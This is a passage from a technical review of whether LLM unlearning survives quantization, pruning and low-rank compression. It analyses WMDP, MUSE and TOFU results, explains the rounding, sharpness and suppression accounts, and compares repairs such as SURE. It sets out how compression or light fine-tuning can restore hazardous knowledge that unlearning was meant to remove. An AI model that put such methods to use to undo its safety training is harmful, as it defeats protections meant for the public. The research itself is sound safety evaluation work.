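| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 60.3 → 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | SimNPO | 76.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 60.3 → 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | NPO | 53.3 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 60.3 → 53.8 |
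| Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | SimNPO | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 74.1 → 55.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | SimNPO with projection | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 74.1 → 71.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, biology | SimNPO | 73.1 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.7 → 63.1 |

Many of the changes are small enough to be chance. The appendix mentions 100 forget questions, but these methods' scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300. With 300 questions, an accuracy of 26% has a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 300), or about 2.5 points. If the errors at the two precisions were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.6 points, and chance could easily produce a change of up to 7 points. The model answers the same questions both times, which normally narrows this margin, but Sadhu and colleagues don't report how many answers changed. Gradient ascent's 5-point gain on Llama is a net gain of 15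 correct answers.

The main table has 30 WMDP comparisons for the five methods listed above. Accuracy rose in 15, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 9, and the average change was a gain of 1.6 points. Only two gains exceed 7 points, both on Qwen 3 8B and cybersecurity. These look like real recovery, since NF4 restored about half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed from the full-precision original. The projected version of SimNPO is the stronger evidence, because that model had kept nearly all of its MMLU accuracy, so unlearning had not simply damaged it in general.

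This test also lacks a control. According to the main table's caption, the original models weren't quantized because their gap would be zero by definition. But rounding can change any model's accuracy, so the gap need not be zero. Appendix tables nevertheless list the same score for each original model at both precisions. These numbers therefore don't show how close the two Qwen models came to a quantized model that hadn't undergone unlearning.

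Sadhu and colleagues describe their results as a dual failure, in which methods that make a model forget lose that effect under NF4, and methods whose effect survives NF4 had hardly changed the model. The second finding holds for the smaller models. On the three Llama and Qwen models with 3 or 4 billion weights, NPO and the two versions of SimNPO lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points, and in some cases accuracy went up. Quantization gaps near zero would make these methods look robust, but the methods had removed little for quantization to restore.

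The results for the 8-billion-weight models fit less well with the paper's claim that no existing method both makes a model forget and survives quantization. NPO lowered Llama's chemistry score to chance level and kept most of its MMLU accuracy, and the chemistry score did not recover after NF4 quantization. This result in the paper's table is a counterexample to the claim, though it comes from one run on one topic.

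In the same paper's test on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, quantization hardly changed the memorization scores, although the introduction presents the pattern as holding there too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five methods cut the memorization score from 0.365 to 0.013 or less, and no score exceeded 0.016 after NF4 quantization. These models' scores on the benchmark's utility measure had also dropped to nearly zero, so the result is closer to the total collapse of unconstrained gradient ascent than to successful unlearning. Qwen 3 8B scored only 0.024 before unlearning, so there was almost nothing to unlearn.

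### Rounded adapters and merged weights

Unlearning can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains only an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A developer can ship the adapter separately or merge it by permanently adding the product to the weights. This choice determines which numbers later quantization rounds.

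Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained adapters to make Llama 3 8B unlearn 400 TOFU questions, with the base model in NF4, and then simulated rounding the adapter weights to 4 bits. Forget accuracy, their measure of how well the model still answers questions about the forgotten authors, rose from 0.8% to 15.1% for gradient difference and from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent. Accuracy on the retained authors barely changed. In a Mistral 7B model unlearned by gradient ascent, forget accuracy rose from 9.2% to 39.2%.

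In an appendix, they merged the adapters into the base model, saved it at 16 bits, and quantized it with bitsandbytes, the library many users would run. After this, the recovery at 4 bits disappeared. The table shows forget accuracy in percent. The SalUn method changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

| Method | Adapter, before rounding | Adapter, simulated 4-bit | Merged, 16-bit | Merged, real 8-bit | Merged, real NF4 |
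|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8 | 26.2 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| SalUn | 1.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

Khan and Sohel warn that a user can restore erased data with a one-line instruction to load a model in 4 bits. The paper's appendix tested roughly this on merged models, and forget accuracy fell. The simulated attack instead rounds the small adapter matrices, which users usually leave at 16 bits. The merged results don't prove lasting erasure, though, because the appendix doesn't report retain accuracy, and a damaged model could also score 0.3%.

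The simulated 8-bit results look faulty. Forget accuracy is exactly zero for every method, including three that had never really unlearned. NPO's forget accuracy was 63.6% before rounding and 61.3% at 4 bits, so a drop to zero at 8 bits, a finer precision, makes little sense. Khan and Sohel take the zeros as evidence that 8-bit quantization is harmless, but their own test with real 8-bit quantization gives forget accuracies of 11.0%, 7.1% and 4.2%.

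One possible cause is that the 8-bit simulation uses one scale for all the weights, so a single large weight could make the levels too coarse for the rest. Retain accuracy at 8 bits would show whether the simulation had broken the models, but the paper doesn't report it. The 4-bit simulation avoids the single-scale problem by giving each row of weights its own scale, but it's hard to put much trust in it without a closer match to real software.

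Rounding raised forget accuracy only on TOFU, although Khan and Sohel conclude that recovery gets worse on harder data. On questions about ten historical figures, rounding lowered forget accuracy for gradient ascent (from 11.0% to 3.0%), gradient difference and SalUn. On MUSE news, all three methods were still at 47% or 48% after unlearning and fell slightly after rounding. The rise on TOFU also varied a lot between runs. With identical settings, SalUn's simulated 4-bit score was 5.1%, 14.7% and 10.2% for three random seeds. The paper lists results from only one seed for the other baselines.

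### Pruning and low-rank compression after unlearning

Far fewer studies have tested pruning after unlearning, and almost none have tested low-rank compression. The widest comparison is a two-week student project from 2026, which applied quantization, magnitude pruning and truncated singular value decomposition to unlearned copies of Llama 3.2 1B. It again used TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The target model scored 0.881, and a model trained without the forget set scored 0.116.

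Three unlearning methods passed an initial screening. NPO left the probability at 0.209, SimNPO left it at 0.075, and a third method, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, left it at 0.017. The project excluded gradient difference, which made the model forget hardly anything, and RMU, which either failed to make the model forget or made it produce incoherent text at this size.

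Quantization to 4 bits raised NPO's probability from 0.209 to 0.353. The project counts this as 22% recovery, meaning 22% of the distance from the unlearned model to the full-precision target. Magnitude pruning recovered more, with a peak of 42% at 20% sparsity, but the models no longer worked at 50% sparsity and above. The other two methods never recovered more than 3% in any copy that still worked.

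Low-rank compression wasn't meaningfully tested because plain truncation was too crude for this model. Keeping 95% or fewer of the singular values destroyed the model's usefulness. Keeping 99% still halved it, and the probability of the forgotten answers fell further. More careful low-rank methods might behave differently, but there seems to be no stronger study of them after unlearning.

Even the 42% made little difference in practice. On 20 of the forgotten questions, neither the 4-bit copy nor the pruned copy of the NPO model wrote out the names, book titles or awards that it had unlearned. The two results are compatible because the software measures an answer's probability by feeding in the correct words so far and checking how likely the next one is. In free generation, the model has to produce the first words itself, and an early mistake leads to a different answer.

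The project is weak evidence on its own. It used one small model, one forget set and one run of each experiment, so nobody knows how much the 42% would change with another seed. It tested 15% and 20% sparsity only for NPO, after an earlier sweep showed signs of a peak there, so the other methods might have peaks it missed. NPO also started well above the retrained model's 0.116, and may have recovered more because it had forgotten less. The project measured recovery against an uncompressed target, so it doesn't show how pruning or rounding would affect a model that had never unlearned.

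*TRACE* (2026) is mainly about a different attack on unlearned models, but it includes one pruning test on a larger model. It used Wanda to prune a Llama 2 7B model that had been trained with NPO to unlearn MUSE passages, then measured the model's perplexity on those passages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a low value means the model predicts the text easily.

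| Sparsity | Perplexity on the unlearned passages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.07 |
| 10% | 17.50 |
| 30% | 13.58 |
| 50% | 5.07 |

Pruning normally makes a model worse at predicting text, so a drop of two thirds is hard to explain unless pruning removed some of the suppression. But the result comes from a single configuration, with no perplexity for a pruned target or a pruned retrained model and no check that the model was still useful at 50%. The pattern also differs from the student project's, where the peak came at 20% and the model had stopped working by 50%. The two tests used different pruning methods, model sizes and data, any of which could explain the difference.

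Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a third pattern, in which WMDP accuracy was near chance when RMU was combined with 25% sparsity. Together, these tests show that pruning can partly undo unlearning, but they don't establish that any particular sparsity is safe or dangerous.

### Sorting the differences

Some tests found no recovery because of how much the model had forgotten. A model that has forgotten too little shows no recovery because its score is already high, as with SimNPO on Qwen 3 4B or all three methods on MUSE news in *DurableUn*. A model that has collapsed may show none because it can no longer answer anything. A test is therefore informative only if the unlearned model scores well below the original and there is evidence that it still works. NPO on Llama's chemistry questions and margin self-correction on MUSE meet both conditions, so the absence of large recovery isn't always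 an artefact of how much the model forgot.

The size of the update is harder to assess because most of these papers don't report it in a comparable way. Sadhu and colleagues do, and they argue that rounding erases nearly all the changes made by ordinary methods because each change is far smaller than a quantization bin. Small updates may make recovery possible, but they don't guarantee it. If rounding had erased nearly all the changes from gradient ascent, Llama's score on the biology questions should have returned to near the original 76.3% after NF4, but it reached only 31.0%.

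Adapters may help unlearning survive quantization. Abitante and colleagues found that changes from full-parameter training are often too small to survive 4-bit rounding, while unlearning concentrated in adapters does survive. The merged NF4 models in *DurableUn* fit that finding, although Khan and Sohel weren't trying to show it. This mostly resolves the apparent contradiction between the paper's two experiments. A change trained through an adapter can survive rounding of the merged weights, but rounding the adapter itself can still damage it.

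The choice of score probably explains much of the remaining gap between WMDP and MUSE. WMDP measures which of four answer letters the model prefers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, argue that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how much a model has forgotten, because it reveals little about what the model writes in free-form answers. A quantized model could regain fragments of a topic without picking the right letter more often. MUSE counts such fragments because it uses ROUGE, which measures shared word sequences.

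The benchmarks also differ in where the knowledge came from. WMDP tests knowledge from original training, while MUSE and TOFU test knowledge from recent fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues note that this fine-tuning lowers general ability, so the starting models differ too. Recovery doesn't require recent fine-tuning, though. Like WMDP, RWKU targets knowledge from original training, but it scores written answers, and 4-bit quantization restored about half of what gradient ascent had removed. This suggests that the form of the question matters more than where the knowledge came from, but no one has yet tested the same unlearned and quantized models with multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities and free generation.

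## Theories of why small numeric changes reverse unlearning

There are three main accounts of why compression can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In the rounding account, quantization cancels the changes that unlearning made, because those changes are too small to move most weights to a different quantization level. In the sharpness account, unlearning holds only while the weights stay very close to their exact values, and rounding moves them too far. In the suppression account, unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a small correction that hides it, and compression damages the correction more than the knowledge. More than one account could be true of the same model, but the accounts predict different results for some fairly simple experiments.

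### Rounding

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the formula for round-to-nearest quantization:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|\mathbf{w}|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here *w* is a weight, *N* is the number of bits, and max|**w**| is the largest absolute value in the weight's block. Δ is the step, the distance between neighbouring levels. Some software divides by 2^(N−1) − 1 instead, which makes the step slightly larger. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest level, so the range of weights that round to the same level, called a bin, is one step wide.

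If the largest weight is 200, the quantization step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 10 to 8. At 4 bits, 10/25 is 0.4 and 8/25 is 0.32, and both round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, dividing by the smaller step gives about 6.4 and 5.1, which round to 6 and 5, so the stored weight drops from about 9.4 to 7.8. If the 4-bit rounding erases the change in most weights, a 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is almost identical to a 4-bit copy of the target model and retains almost as much knowledge of the forget set.

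Unlearning changes weights very little, partly because researchers choose low learning rates, so each training step moves the weights only slightly. Zhang and colleagues list peak rates of 0.00001 for MUSE, 0.0000005 to 0.00001 for TOFU, and 0.00000001 to 0.00001 for RWKU. The original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. Higher rates make unlearning more likely to ruin the model's general abilities. The retain loss also limits the changes, because it penalizes those that damage predictions on the retain set.

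If this account is right, a 4-bit unlearned model should match the 4-bit target on every measure, including those unrelated to forgetting. The news model unlearned by NPO with the KL penalty fits this prediction closely. After rounding, it was within 0.7 points of the rounded target on all four MUSE measures. The Harry Potter models fit less well. The one unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training still scored 67 points below the rounded target on the wording of the novels, so rounding can't have reversed all the effects of unlearning on that model.

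### How small the updates are

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared the weights of a Llama 2 7B news model before and after gradient ascent with retain training. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. They then quantized both models and counted the weights that fell into the same bin in both, first with one scale for the whole model and then with a scale for each matrix.

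| Precision | Bin width, one scale for the model | Same bin, one scale for the model | Same bin, one scale per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.19% | 83.44% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% | 99.94% |

In Mishra and Mehreen's tests at 4 bits, the unlearned model had a verbatim score of 24.4 on the forgotten news articles, and the original model had 36.2. These scores don't support their conclusion that the quantized unlearned model is functionally indistinguishable from the original.

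The scales probably explain much of this mismatch. Real 4-bit software sets a separate scale for each block of weights, which makes the bins far narrower than 0.268. The software Mishra and Mehreen used for the test scores also left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the normalization layers at full precision, so any unlearning changes there survived.

Sadhu and colleagues derive a limit on the size of updates. Suppose a developer allows the retain loss to rise by at most ε, and unlearning spreads its changes evenly over *n* weights. If F̄ is the average sensitivity of the retain loss to a weight (its Fisher information), moving every weight by δ raises the loss by about ½*n*F̄δ². The largest allowed update is therefore

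$$|\delta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\bar F}}$$

With 8.03 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F̄ around 1, the limit is about 0.0000022. Sadhu and colleagues put the narrowest NF4 bins in the relevant layers of Llama 3.1 8B at about 0.00084, roughly 380 times the limit. They chose to multiply the bin width by 0.704 as a margin, and without that factor the bins would be 0.0012 wide. For gradient ascent on all weights, they measured a root-mean-square update of 0.0000012.

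The formula limits only the typical update. Under the same assumptions, a single weight could move by 0.2 if unlearning changed no others. The retain limit also can't explain why the measured update was small, because gradient ascent had already reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to chance. The learning rate and the number of training steps are likelier reasons. Still, changes of only about a millionth per weight were enough to ruin the model.

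### Why small updates need not vanish

Sadhu and colleagues infer that updates this small round to zero, and Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the step to show up after quantization. But a smaller change can show up if it moves a weight across the edge between two bins. In the 4-bit example above, one edge is at 12.5, so lowering a weight from 13 to 11, also a change of 2, lowers its rounded value from 25 to 0.

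A short calculation shows how much this matters. It is a piece of reasoning, not an experimental result. Assume that weights lie evenly within their bins and that unlearning moves a weight by δ, which is less than one step. The weight crosses into the next bin if it started within |δ| of the edge ahead of it, which has a probability of |δ|/Δ. Its rounded value then changes by a full Δ. The average change after rounding is

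$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}\times\Delta=|\delta|$$

in the same direction as the original update. For example, if unlearning lowers 100 evenly placed weights by 2 each, about 8 of them cross an edge and drop by 25. The total drop is 200, the same as before rounding.

If unlearning changes each weight by 0.000001 and the quantization bins are 0.00084 wide, about 1 weight in 840 moves to a new bin. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 9.5 million weights. The quantized value of each one changes by a full bin width, which is 840 times the change unlearning made. Rounding therefore concentrates the update in a small fraction of the weights but doesn't shrink it on average.

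Bin overlap is a poor measure of what rounding erases, because it counts how many weights changed bins but ignores how far they moved. In Mishra and Mehreen's 8-bit results, about 99% of the weights were in the same bin before and after unlearning. Yet Zhang and colleagues, using the same unlearning method and news data, found little or no recovery of the forgotten material at 8 bits. Even an overlap of 99.94% therefore doesn't prove that rounding has undone the forgetting.

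The size of the updates therefore can't explain recovery on its own. Something else must weaken them, most plausibly noise, the uneven placement of weights within quantization bins, or the way a network responds to its weights.

Noise matters because the number of weights that change bins varies from row to row. An output in a typical layer may depend on a row of 4,096 weights. If 1 in 840 weights changes bins, about five in that row will change on average, but there could easily be three or seven. The surviving update is therefore about right over the whole model but unreliable in any single row, and unlearning may depend on precise changes in particular rows.

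The assumption that weights are evenly placed is only approximate, and uneven placement can increase or reduce the number that change bins. Mishra and Mehreen used a single scale for the whole model. If the weights were evenly placed, 0.18% of them would be expected to change bins at 8 bits, but they found 0.81%. At 4 bits, the expected share was 0.01%, and they found less than half of that.

Placement matters most when the weights start exactly on the levels that a later rounding step uses. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *DAQ*. They fine-tuned the language model DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues in a distinctive style, then rounded it to FP8, an 8-bit format. The style score, which ranges from 0 to 2, rose from 0.215 to 1.709 with fine-tuning and fell to 1.081 after rounding with one scaling factor per block. When they searched for scaling factors that minimized the rounding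 error, the style score fell as low as 0.260, close to the original model's score. General ability hardly declined in either case.

Yu and colleagues explain this with the example of a weight that fine-tuning moves from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding returns to 5.0. The example works because the weight starts at a value the quantized format can represent. If fine-tuning had moved it from 5.3 to 5.6, the rounded value would have changed from 5 to 6, exaggerating the update. The assumption that weights start at representable values is realistic for this model because its developer released the weights in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning. A search for the scales that minimize rounding error would probably find scales close to the old ones, so most updated weights would round back to their starting values.

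Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, found a clearer case in ternary models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. Developers fine-tune these models through a higher-precision copy of the weights, which starts with values in bf16, a common 16-bit format. After fine-tuning, their export tools round the copy back to bf16 before converting it to the three values. When Falcon-E 1B was fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, this rounding reversed 96% of the changes from 0 to −1 or +1. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 58.8% to 0.8% when answers had to follow the required format, and to 47.1% when any final number counted. At a much higher learning rate, the rounding reversed only 0.6% of the changes and accuracy did not detectably fall. Even 16-bit rounding can therefore erase small updates when the weights start at values the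 format represents exactly.

The MUSE models did not start on 4-bit levels, so this can't directly explain their recovery at 4 bits. But something similar may happen during unlearning. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight that changes by 0.00001 in a training step rounds back to its previous value. Yuan and Yuan found this flaw in Zhang and colleagues' code, and it could also explain why 83% of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's study didn't change. Fixing the flaw almost eliminated recovery in FP4, which is good evidence that the size of the accumulated update matters in practice.

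A network's output also doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so a few large jumps in the weights can have a different effect from many tiny shifts with the same average. Scoring adds a threshold, because the result depends on which word the model ranks first. Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of the right word to 30%, just below a wrong word at 35%. A slightly weaker update could swap the two, and the model would then write the right word. Reciting a passage depends on getting one word after another right, so rounding could restore much of the text even if it weakened the update only partly.

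The way the target models were trained suggests that unlearning is fragile for some reason besides the size of its steps. They learned the Harry Potter novels at a constant learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. If 4-bit rounding cancelled everything learned at this rate, it should have removed the novels too, but the rounded target kept 85.3 of its 99.8 points for verbatim memorization. The amount of training was also similar, at about 8 million tokens for learning and 5.5 million tokens of the novels for unlearning. The comparison isn't decisive, because the retain loss may have made the unlearning update smaller.

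### Sharp and flat regions

Wang and colleagues explain the fragility by the shape of the loss around the unlearned model. They treat quantization as a displacement ΔW, the difference between the rounded weights W_Q and the original weights W, and approximate its effect with a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_Q)\approx\mathcal{L}(W)+g^{\top}\Delta W+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W^{\top}H\,\Delta W$$

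The gradient *g* is the slope of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian *H* describes its curvature, or how fast the slope changes. At the bottom of a basin the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how much a small displacement raises the loss. In one dimension, a displacement of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

Forgetting may hold only in a narrow region of weight space because unlearning starts from a model that knows the material and moves its weights very little, so the unlearned model stays close to the original. Rounding moves the weights much further. If weights lie evenly in bins 0.00084 wide, the typical rounding error is about 0.00024, some 200 times the typical update that Sadhu and colleagues measured. 4-bit models still work, so their general abilities evidently survive a change that large, but forgetting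 may not.

Random rounding errors can restore the knowledge only if the region of weights where it stays forgotten is narrow in a great many directions. The region must be narrow in the direction of the target model, because reversing the unlearning update brings the knowledge back. But in a model with 8 billion weights, a random displacement points almost entirely in other directions. Even one 200 times as long as the update typically reverses or extends it by only about 0.2%.

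Wang and colleagues moved the weights of an unlearned MUSE news model along two random directions and plotted the forget and retain losses on a grid. The forget loss formed a steep, narrow basin, while the retain loss was much flatter. Because the weight space has so many dimensions, even one random direction reflects the average curvature over all directions fairly well. However, the plots cover only one model, and they are relevant to quantization only if they extend about as far as rounding moves the weights.

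The theory that goes with the plots has a problem with signs. Wang and colleagues write the unlearning objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unl}}=\mathcal{L}_r-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_f$$

where λ sets the weight of forgetting. The minus sign means that unlearning tries to raise the forget loss L_f, which is low when the model predicts the forgotten text well. Their main theorem considers a line on which the retain loss is lowest at 0 and the forget loss is lowest at *d*, and approximates each by a parabola with curvature F_r or F_f. The unlearned model then settles at

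$$w^*=-\frac{\lambda F_f\,d}{F_r-\lambda F_f}$$

provided that F_r is larger than λF_f. This point is on the far side of 0 from *d*. With F_r = 2 and F_f, λ and *d* all equal to 1, it is −1, and the forget loss there is 2. Moving the model by 0.5 in either direction gives forget losses of 1.125 and 3.125, with an average of 2.125. In this example, random displacements therefore make the model forget slightly more on average, because the forget loss curves upwards.

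Curvature could bring knowledge back only if the unlearned model were near a peak of the prediction loss on the forgotten text. The plots may show such a peak upside down, as a basin, but the theorem does not describe one. Under the theorem's assumptions, recovery has to come mainly from the slope term, which requires rounding to push the model towards the target more often than away from it. That would happen if rounding cancelled part of the update, as in the rounding account. A full explanation may therefore need both accounts, with rounding pushing the model towards the target and a steep forget loss giving that small push a noticeable effect.

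The sharpness account fits the difference between 4 and 8 bits. The 8-bit step is a sixteenth of the 4-bit step, so the curvature term, which scales with the square of the step, should be about 256 times smaller. The rounding account also predicts much less recovery at 8 bits, so this difference doesn't favor either account.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more general evidence that flat regions tolerate quantization. It used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. In models with 60 million weights trained on a large amount of text, this method reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization by a factor of two to three. It also reduced the damage from random noise added directly to the weights. These experiments support the account only indirectly, because they measured how well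 models retain what they have learned and did not test whether unlearning persists.

### Suppression and erasure

Two unlearned models can give the same wrong answers for different reasons. Sadhu and colleagues distinguish erasure, in which unlearning has dismantled the parts of the model that produced the right answer, from suppression, in which those parts still work but a later layer redirects their output, for example to a refusal. They expect suppression to be fragile under quantization, new prompts or a little further training.

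This could explain why learning survived rounding better than unlearning did. Knowledge of a novel may be spread redundantly over many weights, so the model can still recite the text after every weight loses some precision. A correction that only blocks the output may depend on a more exact balance between weights, so damage to one part of it could let the model recite the text again.

Pruning could also remove such a correction, although this is again mostly reasoning. Magnitude pruning deletes a weight together with any change that unlearning made to it, so it would remove the correction and spare the knowledge only if the correction is mainly in small weights. Wanda, which uses general text to choose the weights it deletes, would delete a correction that acts on inputs active only in text about Harry Potter. The knowledge would survive only if it relied on weights that general text also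 uses. The Llama 2 7B model that became much better at predicting its unlearned passages at 50% sparsity fits this explanation, but nobody checked which changes the pruning had removed.

Low-rank compression could have a similar effect. Suppose the weakest pattern it keeps in a matrix has a strength of 2, and unlearning has added a separate pattern with a strength of 0.5. Compression would remove the added pattern completely and leave the stronger ones unchanged. This is plausible because Sadhu and colleagues report an average weight of about 0.009 in the layers they studied, some 7,000 times the typical update. But an update that slightly adjusts strong patterns would mostly survive. Knowledge of rare facts may also be in weak patterns, so compression could remove it too. In the one small test so far, compression made the forgotten answers even less likely, though it also badly damaged the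 model.

Benign relearning gives the suppression account some support. In benign relearning, researchers briefly train an unlearned model on harmless text that doesn't contain the forgotten material. If the model regains the material, its weights must still have held it. Sadhu and colleagues cite *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which models that appeared to have forgotten material regained their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* describes a growing number of studies in which simple processing or light attacks recover unlearned knowledge.

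The strength of evidence from relearning depends on the training text. Text on a related topic may reteach the model some of the answers or help it guess, so researchers should give a retrained model the same extra training and compare the two. Relearning can also fail, since fine-tuning was among the attacks by Lynch and colleagues that recovered little. All three accounts imply that some knowledge remains in the unlearned weights, so the ease with which training undoes the forgetting doesn't show how rounding undoes it.

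Sadhu and colleagues tried to measure suppression directly. Their method, circuit attribution divergence, estimates how much each connection in the original model contributes to the right answers. It then repeats the estimate on the unlearned model and divides the total change by the original total. A score near 0 means the original pathway is intact, and a score near 1 means unlearning has largely dismantled it.

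The results don't fit the suppression account well. If intact pathways made forgetting fragile, quantization should have restored more accuracy after unlearning with LUNAR, a method that redirects a model's activations by changing a single part of one layer. LUNAR scored only 0.04 on Llama 3.1 8B and the biology questions, so the pathway seemed intact, but quantization restored only 12% of the accuracy lost relative to the full-precision original. SimNPO scored 0.63 on Qwen 3 8B and the cybersecurity questions, yet quantization restored half of the lost accuracy.

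These scores are weak evidence, though. For SimNPO and the four other gradient-based methods, the paper lists identical numbers for attribution divergence and for the change in the pathway's activations. Two different measures are unlikely to match to three decimal places in every test, so some of the numbers may not measure attribution.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The most direct test of the rounding account is to measure how much of the update survives. If W is the target model's weights and δ is the unlearning update, the surviving share is

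$$s=\frac{\langle Q(W+\delta)-Q(W),\;\delta\rangle}{\langle\delta,\delta\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. If rounding cancels the update, *s* is close to 0. If weights lie evenly within their bins, *s* is close to 1, even when more than 99% of the weights stay in the same bin. Anyone with both sets of weights could calculate it without running the model.

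Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would test the sharpness account, because it moves the model just as far but doesn't systematically reverse the update. Another test is to quantize the target model and then add the unlearning update at full precision, so that the resulting model has all of the rounding error and all of the update.

| Experiment | Rounding account | Sharpness account | Suppression account |
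|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the surviving share *s* at 4 bits | Near 0 in models that recover | Can be near 1 even in models that recover | Low in the parts that hold the correction |
| Add noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error | Little recovery | About as much recovery as at 4 bits | Recovery mainly when the noise hits the correction |
| Quantize the target, then add the full update | The model forgets again | The knowledge remains | The model mostly forgets again |
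| Undo the update in a few layers, without quantization | Recovery depends on how much of the update is undone | No clear prediction | Nearly full recovery if those layers hold the correction |

These experiments would be most useful on models that behaved differently under quantization, such as the news model that almost matched its rounded target and the Llama model whose biology score rose by only 5 points. If *s* were near 0 for the news model and near 1 for the Llama model, the rounding account would explain much of the disagreement between the benchmarks. If *s* were near 1 for both, rounding would not have cancelled the news model's update, and the noise test would be the next one to run.

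## Repairs as tests of the theories

Attempts to make unlearning survive quantization also test theories of why it fails. If knowledge returns because the unlearning updates are too small, larger updates should prevent the recovery. If forgetting holds only in a narrow region of weight space, training the model to tolerate rounding errors should keep the knowledge from returning. These tests are informative only if the unrepaired model recovers the knowledge when quantized to 4 bits, and if the repaired model forgets at full precision and can still answer other questions.

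Few of the published repairs meet these conditions. SURE, which raises the learning rate in selected parts of the model, clearly prevents a recovery that happens without it but makes the model less useful. The evidence is weaker for low-rank adapters merged before rounding, QUAIL's margin on output scores, MANSU's minimum update size, and DurableUn-SAF, which simulates rounding during unlearning. The table gives one leading result for each repair. The two middle columns show scores on the forgotten material, so lower is better.

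| Repair and test | Without the repair, full → 4-bit | With the repair, full → 4-bit | Utility, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE: NPO + retain training, novels, verbatim | 3.2 → 66.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| Merged adapters: gradient ascent + KL, novels, knowledge | 34.6 → 23.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 44.1 → 50.3 |
| QUAIL: gradient ascent + retain training, news, verbatim | 0.0 → 24.4 | 26.1 → 35.0 | 49.0 → 50.2 |
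| MANSU: Llama 3.1 8B, biology questions | 51.3 → 50.5 | 43.0 → 39.0 | 47.1 → 57.3 |
| DurableUn-SAF: gradient ascent, TOFU | 2.8 → 26.2 | 4.0 → 4.4 | 54.0 → 4.7 |

Utility is the score on retained data at 4 bits, except for MANSU, where it is MMLU accuracy at full precision. The MANSU row compares the full method with a version that has no minimum update size.

### SURE: a higher learning rate in selected modules

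Zhang and colleagues based SURE on their own explanation, that rounding erases small updates. The obvious remedy is a higher learning rate, but training every weight that fast tends to wreck the model. SURE therefore scores each module *i*, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, by the size of the forget loss's gradient before unlearning starts:

$$s_i=\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big\|$$

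A high score means small changes to the module strongly affect how well the model predicts the forget set. SURE trains only the modules with the top 1%, 5% or 10% of scores. The learning rate in the reported runs was 0.0001, ten times the usual rate for MUSE.

The next table shows the 4-bit results on the Harry Potter novels, each without and then with SURE.

| Method | Verbatim | Knowledge | Retain |
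|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

SURE removed nearly all the recovery of the novels' wording. The result for NPO with retain training is the most useful for testing the theories, because Zhang and colleagues kept the weight of the retain loss at 300 in both versions, whereas they changed it for the other three methods.

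SURE helped less with knowledge of the facts. After quantization, the model trained using NPO with KL and SURE still scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, about the same as a quantized model that had never gone through unlearning (36.8). Quantization did not bring this knowledge back, because the model already scored 37.8 at full precision. The full-precision score without SURE was 22.7, so SURE made this model forget less in the first place.

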